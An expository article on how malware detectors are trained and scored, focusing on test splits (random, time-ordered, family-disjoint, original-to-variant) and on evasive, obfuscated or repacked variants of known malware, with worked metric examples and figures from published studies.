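# Testing malware detectors on evasive variants of known malware: training on originals, testing on variants

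## How malware detectors learn and how they are scored

Malware is software written to do harm, for example by stealing passwords or encrypting a victim's files for ransom. A malware detector is a program that labels files as malicious or benign. There are too many new files for people to examine one by one. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that the testing institute AV-TEST and the antivirus company Kaspersky each registered more than 400,000 new malicious programs a day in 2022. Attackers also keep altering existing malicious programs (the originals) to produce variants, so one way to test a detector is to train it on originals and score it on their variants.

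### From signatures to learned detectors

The simplest way to detect malware is to look up a file's hash in a blocklist of hashes of known malware. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a standard function, such as SHA-256, computes from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash and different files practically never do, so researchers use hashes to identify files. A blocklist catches only exact copies of known malware, because changing a single byte changes the hash. Scanners can also search files for a signature, which is a pattern found in known malware, such as a distinctive run of bytes. A signature still works on a modified file as long as the changes leave the pattern intact.

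A learned detector replaces the hand-picked pattern with a rule that a computer derives from examples. The developer starts with a large set of files already labelled "malicious" or "benign" and turns each one into a list of numbers, its features. Static features come from reading the file without running it. For Windows programs, the static features that Dambra and colleagues used included 29 values from the file's header, 3,732 yes-or-no entries for imported system functions and 10,402 more for readable strings of text. Behavioural (or dynamic) features come from running the program and recording what it does. Dambra and colleagues ran each file for up to five minutes in a sandbox (an isolated machine) and recorded which files the program wrote and which internet domains it contacted.

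Static features are much easier to collect, and most published detectors rely on them. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) reviewed 158 learned detectors for Android and found that 82% used only static features, 9% only behavioural ones and 9% both. Behaviour ought to be harder to disguise than the bytes of a file, but some malware does nothing when it detects a sandbox. In tests by Dambra and colleagues, static features caught an average of 96.7% of malware across 13 broad types, and behavioural features caught 92.0%. Despite its lower average, the behavioural detector perfectly separated 465 of 670 groups of related malware from benign software, against 242 for the static one, but it missed every sample in some of the other groups.

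Training comes next. The easiest case to follow is a linear detector such as Drebin, an Android detector from 2014 that later researchers often use for comparison. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, a study of bias in malware tests, write its score for a file as

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where each $x_i$ is a feature (1 if the file has it, 0 if not) and each $w_i$ is a weight. Training means adjusting the weights until malicious training files tend to score high and benign ones low. Other detectors combine hundreds of small decision trees or use a neural network, but they too end in a score. The developer then picks an alarm threshold, and the detector flags every file that scores at or above it. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed malware.

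This procedure can give weight to any feature that separates the two groups, even one unrelated to the harmful part of a program. Tegegn and Rubin showed that a deliberately naive detector using only package names, the labels programmers give to bundles of code, scored only about 5% below Drebin, the best of the six published detectors in their comparison. A package name can change in a variant while the malicious function stays the same.

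Commercial products use these methods in sequence. They usually start with blocklists and signatures, then apply learned detectors with static features, and finally use behavioural detection on the files that the earlier stages could not settle (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*).

### Where the labels come from

Researchers can rarely establish by hand what hundreds of thousands of files do, so most rely on VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files past roughly 70 antivirus engines from different vendors. VirusTotal first looks up a file's SHA-256 hash in its records and forwards only unknown files to the engines, as *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) explains. It then reports how many engines flagged the file as malicious, such as 34 out of 72 in an example from *MH-1M*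 (2025), a paper on a large Android dataset. The researcher has to choose a vote threshold, the number of engines at which a file counts as malicious. *MH-1M* recommends four.

The number of engines that flag a file changes over time. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues had 65 engines scan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. Individual engines often switched their verdict on a file, and more than half of these switches were reversed the next day. Combining the engines' votes gave steadier labels, which mostly stayed the same with any threshold from 2 to 39 engines. A stable label can still be wrong. Thresholds below 15 struck a good balance between missed malware and benign files wrongly flagged, but no threshold worked well when the benign files were obfuscated (their code disguised, as some legitimate companies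 do to protect it). Some engines also agreed so closely that their votes were hardly independent. Earlier research had mostly ignored these problems. Of the 115 papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 50 let a single engine decide the label and 104 used a single snapshot of the results.

Labels improve with time because vendors update their engines once they learn of new malware, but someone has to request the new scan. *Maat* (2020) points out that VirusTotal does not rescan stored files automatically, and it found that the accuracy of fixed thresholds on recent Android apps fluctuated within four months. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a delay into the labeling of *EMBER2024*, a dataset of 3.2 million files. They fetched each file's results within a day of its first submission and again at least 90 days later, and they made sure that every seemingly benign file had a fresh scan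 at least 30 days after it first appeared. They labeled a file benign if it had no detections by then, and malicious if at least five engines with no known business ties to one another flagged it. They discarded the rest.

Discarding borderline files makes the labels cleaner and the test easier. Kaya and colleagues defined borderline files as those with at least one but fewer than 20 detections. These files, which a deployed detector would also have to judge, made up 27.7% of the programs in their test set from real users' computers.

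Votes are least reliable on the files that antivirus engines miss. This is a particular problem for tests on variants, since some variants are interesting precisely because engines miss them. A malicious file that gets past every engine, even on the rescan, enters the dataset as benign. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), which describes a collection of macOS malware, reports files with no detections that later turned out to be linked to malicious behaviour. *AndroTruth* (2025) avoids the vote by taking its labels from experts' technical reports. It found that more than 42 engines flagged even the hardest samples of Cookiethief, one kind of Android malware, while some samples of another kind, Gigabud, got past every engine. A vote would have labelled those Gigabud samples benign, and a detector that caught them would have been scored as raising false alarms.

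### Malware families

A malware family is a group of malicious programs derived from one code base. Vendors' definitions are somewhat wider. Microsoft, for example, groups malware by common characteristics, including attribution to the same authors. It gives each distinct version within a family its own letter code, so ".AF" follows ".AE".

Family names usually come from the same antivirus engines as the malicious labels, and the engines agree even less on a file's family than on whether it is malicious. In a set of 2.47 million Android malware samples, any two engines had at best 29% of their families in common, according to *An Analysis of Android Malware*. Researchers therefore use tools that collect all the names for a file and pick the most likely one. Dambra and colleagues ran one of these tools, AVClass2, on 239,417 samples. When they ran it again 54 days after they had finished collecting,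 9.7% of the samples had moved to a different family. A newer tool, *ClarAVy* (2025), which supplied the family names in EMBER2024, was on average 11.44 percentage points more accurate than the original AVClass. Even so, any test that sorts files by family will put some in the wrong family.

### What the scores count

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign files, and a detector flags 900 of the malicious files and 90 of the benign ones.

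- **Recall** is the share of malicious files that the detector flags: 900 / 1,000 = 90%. Many papers call it the true positive rate.
- **False positive rate** is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags: 90 / 9,000 = 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are correct: 900 / 990 = 90.9%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 90.5%. It lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would.

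Plain accuracy, the share of all files the detector labels correctly, is 98.1% here. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 90%.

Now keep the detector and the total of 10,000 files, and change only the share of malware.

| Malicious files | Benign files | Malware caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
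| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 90% | 98.9% | 94.2% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90 | 90% | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 90 | 99 | 90% | 47.6% | 62.3% |

In the last row more than half of the alarms are false, although the detector is no worse than before. Recall depends only on the malicious files and the false positive rate only on the benign ones, so neither moves. Precision mixes the two groups. If $\pi$ is the share of malware, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then

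$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

and precision falls as $\pi$ does. The effect is large in real tests too. When Tegegn and Rubin went from equal numbers of benign and malicious apps to nine benign apps for each malicious one, recall stayed the same and the F1 of the six published detectors dropped by 19.7% on average.

The right share of malware in a test set depends on where the detector will be used. Kan and colleagues collected estimates for Android that range from about 6% to 16.3%, and they note that malware is the majority among program files in download records. Precision measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to precision in another. Recall carries over better, but only if the malicious files are of the same kind. Removing malware at random does not affect recall, but replacing originals with variants can change it a great deal.

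All four measures also depend on the alarm threshold. To compare detectors fairly, researchers often set the threshold so that the false positive rate is 1% and report the recall at that point, although Joyce and colleagues point out that many real uses need a rate below 0.1%. Researchers can also plot recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, ROC AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Most of the area lies at false positive rates too high for any user to accept, so a detector can have a respectable ROC AUC and still detect poorly at an acceptable rate. One detector in the study by Kaya and colleagues had an ROC AUC of 0.88 but caught only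 about half of the malware at a 1% false positive rate.

Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it is PR AUC, which some papers report as average precision. PR AUC depends on the share of malware in the data because precision does. Guessing gives an area equal to that share, so about 0.1 in the first example and 0.5 in a balanced set. Tegegn and Rubin used PR AUC to measure how well app size alone separates malware from benign apps. In balanced data where malicious and benign apps came from the same store, size reached 51.6%, barely better than guessing. Where the malware came from a different collection, it reached 72.3%.

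### Files kept out of training

A detector that only stored the hash of every malicious training file would score perfectly on those files but catch no others. Researchers therefore keep some files out of training and compute the scores on these alone. Dambra and colleagues used 60% of their files for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for the test. A common refinement is cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into equal parts, often ten, and use each part once as the test set.

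The held-back files are usually chosen at random. A random split assumes that files are "independent and identically distributed", meaning that every file, past or future, is a separate draw from one unchanging pool. If that holds, the score on the held-back files fairly estimates the score on files nobody has seen yet. Malware fits the assumption badly, because its authors change it over time and files from one family resemble each other, so they are not separate draws. Kan and colleagues add that cross-validation will probably place at least one member of every family in the training data, whereas a deployed detector also meets families that did not exist when its training ended.

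Where recordings are made and which files are tested also affect a detector's score. Kaya and colleagues tested behavioural detectors on files newer than the training files. The detectors caught about 95% of malware at a 1% false positive rate when all the recordings came from the same sandbox. On recordings from real users' computers, sandbox-trained detectors caught about 17%, and training on such recordings raised the figure to 49%. Part of the loss came from the choice of test files, since a behavioural detector in a real product receives only the files that earlier stages could not classify. When the researchers kept the sandbox recordings but adjusted the mix of test files to match, the share of malware caught fell from 95% to about 60%.

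## Originals, variants and evasive variants

To interpret a detector's score on variants, readers need to know what counts as a variant. In this kind of test, an original is a known malicious program that the developer already has when training the detector. It need not be the first version of the malware, but test files must be derived from it. A variant is an altered version of an original that keeps the original's malicious function. A transformation is the change that produces a variant, such as obfuscation, recompilation or repacking. An evasive variant is one that a named detector, or a named set of detectors, misses.

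Antivirus companies use "variant" more loosely, as in the letter codes Microsoft gives to versions within a family. Most antivirus naming formats go back to rules drawn up in 1991 by CARO, an organisation of antivirus researchers. According to *Malware naming approaches*, CARO wanted a separate name for every different variant, however minor. That works for a catalogue, but a detector test needs a stricter rule, because a file that differs from a training file only in a few unused bytes will evade a hash blocklist but very few other detection methods.

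### Copies, variants and new programs

An app that someone has only re-signed is the easiest case to classify, because it is still a copy of the original. Every Android app carries a digital signature. Aurangzeb, Aleem and colleagues (2024), in *AndroDex*, a paper on a dataset of obfuscated apps, note that Android rejects an altered app until someone re-signs it. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, describe two apps that differ only in their signing certificate and a version string. Their SHA-256 hashes differ, but their bytecode (the instructions that Android runs) is identical. Flagging a re-signed app shows that a detector does more than look up hashes, but not that it can recognize malware whose code has changed.

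Windows malware contains near-copies too, and some are harder to judge. Vitale (2025), in *On Malware Diversity and Similarity*, compared 66,160 Windows samples from 743 families piece by piece. Almost half of the files had extra data after the end of the program proper, which Windows ignores when loading it. With that data removed, 18,315 of the samples, more than a quarter, were identical to at least one other sample. Many of these are probably copies, but some programs use the extra data when they run. In a self-extracting archive, the program proper is a standard unpacker and the malware is in the appended data. One such unpacker appeared in samples from 12 families, so two files can have the same program proper but contain unrelated malware. A file is therefore a copy only if everything the program uses when it runs is unchanged.

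A recompiled program is usually a variant. Recompiling means translating the same source code into machine code again, perhaps with a different compiler or settings. The program's function stays the same, but how much the file changes is hard to predict. Vitale, citing earlier experiments, notes that a small change of settings can leave the file almost unchanged or alter it throughout. If only a timestamp changes, the result is a copy rather than a variant. Even a heavily changed file tends to keep its stored data, icons and images, which may be enough for a static detector to recognize it.

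Packing compresses or encrypts a program's code on disk and adds a routine that restores it when the program starts. Repacking the same program with a different method or key creates a variant whose file can look nothing like the original, although the restored program does exactly what it did before. How hard the variant is to detect depends on what the detector examines, because static features can change almost completely while a recording of the program's behaviour may hardly change.

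Originals are often packed too. Tools that recognise known packers detected packing in 24% to 37% of Vitale's samples, and a learned classifier, which may overcount, detected it in 84%. A test may therefore compare one packed version of a program with another.

A later release with new functions is a variant as long as it keeps the old malicious function. A password stealer that gains the ability to record the screen is still a password stealer. Its test result is harder to interpret, though, because a detector might flag it for its screen recording, which resembles other malware in the training set, and not for anything it shares with the original. If its developers drop the password theft and reuse the code for another purpose, the new program belongs to the same family but is not a variant in the sense used here. Vitale points out that researchers have never agreed on a definition of a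 family, and the antivirus company G DATA says in its guide to malware names, *Taming the mess of AV detection names* (2019), that there is no clear line between derived code that starts a new family and derived code that is another variant of the old one.

"Function" here means the harm a program does, and the steps it takes to do that harm may change. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026), a study of how to train detectors when samples are scarce, gives the example of a ransomware family that first encrypts files directly and later uses process injection, running its code inside another program's process. The later version is a variant because it descends from the earlier one and still encrypts the victim's files. A behavioural detector could miss it as easily as a static one, since the recorded steps have changed too. Ransomware that another group writes from scratch also encrypts files, but it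 is a new program because it does not descend from anything in the training set. Rullo groups malware into families by shared behavioural intent, which would blur this difference.

### Three sources of test variants

Researchers can make variants themselves, collect later members of known families, or collect files that deployed products missed.

Aurangzeb and colleagues created their variants by running malicious apps from two older datasets through obfuscation tools, so each altered app has a known original. They also obfuscated benign apps. Without these in the test, a detector could score well on the variants by flagging everything obfuscated. Their dataset, AndroDex, also contains images made from the apps' bytes, for use with image classifiers.

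| Apps | Original files | Obfuscated files | Original images | Obfuscated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware from the Drebin dataset | 5,554 | 5,536 | 3,576 | 5,285 |
| Malware from the Kronodroid dataset | 1,588 | 1,600 | 1,586 | 1,562 |
| Benign apps | 5,583 | 4,885 | 4,824 | 4,300 |

The files match up well, but at least 1,700 of the obfuscated Drebin apps have an image while their originals have none. A study that uses the images therefore cannot pair every variant with its original.

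In a complete pair, the original and the variant differ only by a known transformation, so if a detector flags one and misses the other, the transformation is the reason. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on AndroDex originals and tested it on the obfuscated copies, and its accuracy fell by 13.6 points. The same approach works on products whose training data is secret. *On the evaluation of android malware detectors against code-obfuscation techniques* describes a test of ten commercial Android products on 700 obfuscated apps made from Drebin malware. The originals date from 2010 to 2012 and had been public for years, so the vendors very likely knew them.

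Variants made by researchers are limited to the changes that their tools can make. Rullo warns that obfuscation may not reproduce changes like the ransomware's move to process injection, which requires writing new code.

Later family members collected from real attacks contain whatever changes the malware's authors made, usually several at once. In 454 of the 743 families that Vitale examined, no part of the file stayed consistently the same across samples. Only 95 families had a single identifiable cause for their differences. Repacking does not seem to explain the variation in the 454 families, since packed files were about as common there as in the rest.

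Nobody knows which original such a file descends from or which transformations produced it. The only link is the family label, which can be wrong. In Vitale's data, one "family" of 100 samples was really a set of files wrapped by the same commercial protection product, and the malware inside may have come from several families. A tester who relied on the label would have treated them all as variants of one another.

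Joyce and colleagues included in EMBER2024 a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that none of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged at first. About half are 32-bit Windows programs. Their own detectors struggled with these files too. The files are evasive, but they aren't necessarily variants, because they have no known originals. Some may be altered versions of familiar malware, and others may be entirely new.

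### Evasive for which detector, and when

Every file in the challenge set stopped being fully evasive within months. Joyce and colleagues included a file only if enough engines flagged it on a new scan at least 30 days later. The engines had changed by then, while the files had stayed the same. Calling a variant evasive therefore means little without naming the detector and the date of the scan. The same file can evade one product in January but not in March, or evade one product but not its competitor on the same day.

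This matters for how researchers choose test files. Suppose they take a large set of variants, keep only those that detector A misses, and publish the result as a benchmark. A's recall on the benchmark is zero, whatever its quality, because the selection rule fixed that score before the test began. Only other detectors are really tested, and their scores depend on how much they resemble A. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the shares of all variants that A and B catch, and $R_{AB}$ is the share that both catch, then

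$$\text{recall of B on A's misses} = \frac{R_B - R_{AB}}{1 - R_A}$$

Suppose detectors A and B each catch 800 of 1,000 variants, and researchers choose the 200 that A misses as the test set. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, they catch 640 variants in common, so B catches 160 of A's 200 misses, a recall of 80%. Now suppose B uses much the same features as A, and they catch 780 in common. B then catches only 20 of A's misses, a recall of 10%, although its recall on all 1,000 variants is still 80%, the same as A's. If the researchers had chosen the variants that B misses instead, A would have had the 10% recall.

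In the challenge set, A is the whole panel of VirusTotal engines. Every engine scores zero on the first scan by construction, and the five-engine rule for malicious labels constrains the scores on the later scan. The set is therefore useless for ranking those engines, but it can test a new detector. A detector trained on the engines' labels may still miss some of the same malware they do, which would lower its score more here than on an ordinary test set.

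Researchers can also make variants against a chosen detector, altering a program until that detector misses it. Rullo separates this adversarial method from transformations made without reference to any detector. If researchers keep only the variants that evade the chosen detector, its recall is again zero. If they also count the altered programs it still caught, its recall measures only its resistance to that one method. Rullo adds that the method may produce no evasive variants, so the size of the test set is hard to plan.

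### Checking that a variant still works

An altered program that no longer runs cannot harm anyone, so labeling it benign is not a mistake a user would notice. Suppose a transformation breaks 200 of 1,000 files, and a detector flags 760 of the 800 working files and 40 of the 200 broken ones. The reported recall is 80%, but recall on the files that can do harm is 95%. Reported recall can also be too high, if the damage makes broken files look odd and therefore easier to flag.

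Static detectors read only a file's bytes, so their results give almost no sign that a program can no longer run. The MOTIF dataset contains 3,095 Windows malware samples that were disabled before release. Larson and Leach trained and tested an image classifier on the disabled files, and separately on the same files restored to their original state. It identified the correct family for 63.63% of the disabled files and 63.55% of the restored ones.

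The check therefore usually requires running the variant in a sandbox and confirming that it still does what the original did. Rullo describes this as slow and expensive. AndroDex, for example, has 7,136 obfuscated malicious apps and 7,142 originals. Running all of them for five minutes each, the limit Dambra and colleagues set for their Windows samples, would take a single sandbox about 50 days.

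More machines would shorten that, but they would not make the results easier to interpret. A variant that stays idle may be broken, or it may be working as intended, because some malware recognises sandboxes and some waits for instructions from a server that has long since shut down. Running the original under the same conditions helps, because a variant that is idle where its original was active is probably broken. If both are idle, the comparison does not show whether the variant works. Even if the two recordings match, they cover only what the programs did in those few minutes.

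Some datasets, such as AndroDex, were released without testing whether the obfuscated apps still install and run. Aurangzeb and colleagues validated AndroDex by training classifiers on it and reporting their scores. The obfuscation tools are meant to preserve function, so most of the apps may well work, but the share that does is unknown.

Rullo's Phantomware avoids the problem by generating synthetic feature vectors instead of files. It adds vectors resembling those of a malware family to the training data. This is reasonable for training, where an unrealistic example may still be useful, but it would not be suitable for a test, since there may be no working program with those features for a detector to miss.

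Files collected from real attacks also need checking, because some are incomplete. Vitale started with 68,683 samples, of which 2,504 (3.6%) were truncated, meaning that part of the file, about half on average, was lost during collection. Truncated files cannot run. They affected 320 families, and nearly all came from the collection that Dambra and colleagues had used. In one family, 80 samples were a single program cut off at different points. Because they had different hashes and the same family label, a researcher could have mistaken them for 80 variants. Truncation is easy to detect, because a Windows program's header gives the positions and sizes of its parts, and a file shorter than those imply is incomplete.

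### How often researchers test variations

Many published tests contain no deliberate variants. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 571 papers on obfuscation and on the analysis of obfuscated programs, 183 of which dealt with malware. For each paper, the survey recorded the sizes of two sample sets. The original set contains the programs the researchers started with, and the total set contains every distinct file they tested, including altered versions. A study that tests ten programs, each in a plain and an obfuscated version, has an original set of 10 and a total set of 20, so its ratio of total to original is 2.

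The ratio was 1 in 51% of the malware analysis papers, which include work on detection and family classification. The researchers tested malware and benign programs as they found them, without testing variations of either.

The half of the studies in this figure may still have had variants in their data, because De Sutter and colleagues counted every downloaded file as an original, even when it belonged to the same family as another file or was a repackaged version of it. A study with 100 members of one family could have 100 "originals" and a ratio of 1. Any variants in such a study are there by accident, with no record of which file descends from which, so nobody can compute a separate score for them.

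De Sutter and colleagues found most of the recent papers by searching titles for words such as "obfuscation", so the 51% describes researchers already interested in altered programs. Malware detection research as a whole may well test variations less often.

Studies that include altered programs tend to keep the alterations simple. Of the 183 malware papers, 61% used at most three kinds of protection, and researchers mostly applied different kinds to different samples instead of combining them on the same sample. Most of the real families Vitale examined had several overlapping causes of variation, so a detector that handles each transformation on its own may still fail when an attacker combines them.

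Even fewer of the 571 papers, only seven, both introduced a new technique and measured how well it held up against countermeasures that an opponent might adopt. De Sutter and colleagues accept that building some countermeasures would be a research project in itself. But they think that small adaptations are often easy to try, and that reviewers should expect authors to try them.

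## Four ways to divide a malware dataset

A detector's score on a dataset can vary widely depending on which files researchers hold back for testing, because some splits leave close relatives of the test files in the training set and others remove them.

Suppose researchers have 12 originals and make four variants of each, which gives 60 malicious files. Two variants of the same original are siblings. This example leaves out benign files for now because they do not affect which malicious files are related.

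### Random splits

A random split assigns files to training or testing by chance, regardless of their age, family or origin. If 80% of the 60 files go to training and 20% to testing, every set of 12 files is equally likely to become the test set.

Take a variant that landed in the test set. Of the other 59 files, 48 are in training and 11 are in the test set. The variant has no sibling in training only if all three of its siblings are among those 11, and the chance of that is

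$$\frac{11}{59}\times\frac{10}{58}\times\frac{9}{57}\approx 0.005$$

A test variant therefore has at least one sibling in training about 99.5% of the time. Its original is in training 81% of the time (48/59), and all four of its relatives are missing from training less than one time in a thousand. Even with thousands of originals and still four variants of each, the chance of a sibling in training would be 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

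A random split measures how well a detector recognises other files from the same pool as its training files. This is useful for checking that training worked at all. But if the detector flags a test variant, the score doesn't show whether it would have done so without training on the variant's sibling.

The same weakness affects other uses of machine learning. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) describes a software library with 31 ways of splitting text, images, audio and tables. Larson and Shah point out that a model can score well on a random split by interpolating between training examples that resemble the test examples. When they made the test set deliberately unlike the training set, accuracy in text classification fell by up to 36.1 percentage points. But in one dataset the model was as accurate as before, even though the training and test sentences differed so much in length that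 a second classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. Making test files unlike training files makes a test harder only if the differences affect the detector's decisions.

### Time-ordered splits

In a time-ordered split, every training file is older than every test file. In symbols,

$$\text{time}(a) < \text{time}(b)\quad\text{for every training file } a \text{ and test file } b$$

Researchers use this split to estimate how a detector trained today will perform on the files of the coming months or years.

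Date order is one of three constraints in TESSERACT, the testing framework by Kan and colleagues. Another is that the malicious and benign files in each test period, such as a month, must come from that same period. If the benign apps are all newer than the malware, a detector can separate the two groups by looking for Android functions that did not exist when the malware appeared. The third is that the share of malware in the test set should match the estimated share where people will use the detector, which Kan and colleagues put at about 10% for Android.

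To see how much these constraints matter, they broke some of them in tests on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. The table gives F1 for Drebin and for DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. Malware made up 10% of both the training and test sets.

| How the apps were divided | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
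| Malware and benign apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All three constraints met | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Drebin scores well in cross-validation, but its F1 falls by nearly half when it is trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 to 2018. Changes in malware are probably not the only reason, because the detector also has less data to learn from in the time-ordered test. It trains on a single year of apps, compared with nine-tenths of five years of apps in cross-validation.

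Mixing periods gave Drebin a lower score than the correct test did. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) had found the opposite in the original TESSERACT study of 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, where Drebin scored 0.77 with mixed periods and 0.58 with all constraints met. So a mismatch between the dates of malware and benign apps can distort a score in either direction. An unrealistic share of malware can distort it even more. In the larger study, a Drebin detector trained on 90% malware and tested in time order had an F1 of 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.80 when 90% were.

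A detector can score differently on two datasets even when both meet all three constraints. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two respected Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the same years, 2014 to 2018. Transcendent seems to be the collection that Kan and colleagues used, since the size and years match. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on each year, tested them on the next, and summarised each test by its area under time (AUT), roughly the average F1 over the test period. Drebin's AUT averaged 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. The other four detectors also did better on APIGraph.

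Chow and colleagues traced the disagreement to several choices that the TESSERACT constraints leave open. APIGraph's benign apps came from Google Play, while most of its malware came from VirusShare, a malware repository, so a detector can learn to recognise where an app came from. To measure this effect, they drew new samples from Google Play and from a group of other sources. Drebin's F1 was 0.899 when the malware came from one and the benign apps from the other in both training and testing. It fell to 0.082 when they swapped the two sources in the test set only.

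Results also depend on the rule for labelling malware. APIGraph counts an app as malicious if at least 15 antivirus engines flag it, and Transcendent requires only four. The stricter rule discards more borderline apps, which tends to make the test easier. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of four, their best detector's AUT hardly changed, but with a threshold of two it fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

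Even the dates in Transcendent are uncertain, because they come from the creation date stored inside each app, which attackers can change and which Android's development tools have removed by default since 2016. Old malware also keeps resurfacing. Chow and colleagues redrew Transcendent's malware six times by the same rules, using the source collection as it was in 2019 for three versions and in 2025 for the other three. All six covered the same period, but the 2025 versions had, on average, more malware from already known families in their last two years.

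Results also depend partly on chance in the choice of training year, which Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. On Transcendent, Drebin's AUT ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 depending on the year. MalScan, a detector that analyses which functions in an app call which others, scored between 0.42 and 0.53 in three of the four tests but 0.83 in the last, so a paper that reported only the last test would have wrongly ranked it above Drebin. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and spread over several training years. Tegegn and Rubin similarly used 18 time-ordered splits, each with two years of training data and two years of test data. On apps from AndroZoo, a large public collection, F1 ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the period. Each of the six published detectors beat the others on some measure in at least one split.

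A time-ordered split also doesn't measure how well a detector catches variants in particular. Its test malware mixes new families, new versions of old families and old files that have resurfaced, and the overall recall averages over all of them. A detector that catches every variant and misses every new family could get the same score as one that does the reverse. Common ways of cleaning the data can also remove variants. Tegegn and Rubin kept only the latest app under each package name, so that versions of one app would not end up on both sides of the split. This is sensible for their purpose, but it discards pairs of earlier and later versions that a test on variants could use.

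Splitting by date doesn't keep siblings apart either. Suppose that in the 60-file example one new variant of each original appears every year for four years, and the researchers end the training period after the second year. The training set then contains 12 originals and 24 variants, including the original and two siblings of each of the 24 test variants. Real collections may have less overlap. When Larson and Leach split one set of Windows malware by date, 2.3% of the test files had a near-duplicate in training, compared with about 18% in random splits.

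### Family-disjoint splits

A family-disjoint split puts each malware family entirely in training or entirely in testing. If $F_{\text{train}}$ and $F_{\text{test}}$ are the sets of families on the two sides, the condition is

$$F_{\text{train}} \cap F_{\text{test}} = \varnothing$$

In the 60-file example, if each original and its variants form one family, researchers might train on ten families (50 files) and test on the other two (10 files), so that no test file has a relative in training. The detector can then catch the test files only if it has learned something that different families have in common.

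Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) used this kind of split in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* to make public datasets harder. They were concerned that good detectors already score close to 100% on random splits, so researchers with small datasets cannot tell whether a new method is an improvement. The team could not split the files by date because it lacked reliable dates for them.

They first measured how well training on one malware family helps to detect another. They took the 184 most common families in their collection, with 10,000 files each, and trained a separate detector for each family on 8,000 of its files and 8,000 benign ones. The detectors used MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. They then tested every detector on every family, which produced a 184 × 184 grid of recall values. A high value meant that training on one family helped to catch the other.

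Next, Patel and colleagues chose a target recall of 0.9 for an easy split, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.25 for a hard one. They used a random search to find ten training families and ten test families such that all 100 pairings had a recall close to the target. They started with a tolerance of 0.05 and widened it if they could not find enough families. They built ten splits at each level, each with 160,000 training files and 40,000 test files, and tried four detectors on them.

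| Detector | Normal split | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees on static features) | 99.64% | 99.08% | 90.80% | 72.80% |
| Byte n-grams (short sequences of bytes) | 94.87% | 79.48% | 66.06% | 58.52% |
| MalConvGCT (an extended MalConv) | 93.29% | 83.43% | 61.51% | 33.49% |
| MalConv | 91.14% | 85.88% | 63.81% | 44.73% |

Patel and colleagues report these figures as accuracy, but some of them may be recall. Two are below 50%, and a detector that never raised an alarm would be 50% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files.

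XGBoost lost only about half a point on the easy split, which also shares no families between training and testing, so most of its 27-point loss on the hard split must come from the choice of families. A detector's score on new families depends on which ones are tested, and 72.80% is not a forecast for the next family to appear, because the search picked families that were hard for MalConv to connect. Patel and colleagues avoided building XGBoost's own failures into the test by selecting the families with MalConv, a weaker detector.

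In another experiment, they trained MalConv on the ten families that had been least useful for detecting other families. It caught nearly 100% of the malware in those ten families and almost none in the remaining 174. If they had tested it only on a random split of the ten families, it would have looked excellent.

Family-disjoint tests depend heavily on accurate family labels. If one family has two names, its members can end up on both sides of the split, making the test too easy. The families in the test set may also be older than those in training, unless the researchers also split the data by date. Above all, the test excludes every variant of known malware by design, so a detector's score doesn't directly measure how well it detects altered versions of programs its developer already has.

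### Original-to-variant splits

*Testing Malware Detectors* (Christodorescu and Jha, 2004) tested how well virus scanners coped with altered versions of malware they already recognised. Certification laboratories at the time checked scanners against collections of known malware. A scanner had to catch every virus on a regularly updated list of those in circulation, and at least 90% of known viruses that were not circulating. Some researchers also ran old versions of scanners on malware that had appeared since, which amounts to a time-ordered split. As far as Christodorescu and Jha knew, nobody had used obfuscated programs to test malware detectors before.

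Christodorescu and Jha tested three commercial scanners on eight viruses. They first confirmed that the viruses were active and that the scanners detected them in their original form. They then used an automatic tool to make between 31 and 5,592 obfuscated variants of each virus, and gave all three scanners the same files. The researchers did not train anything, since the vendors had already written the signatures, but the eight originals took the place of a training set. The test included no benign files, so it could not measure false alarms, and a scanner that flagged everything would have had a perfect score.

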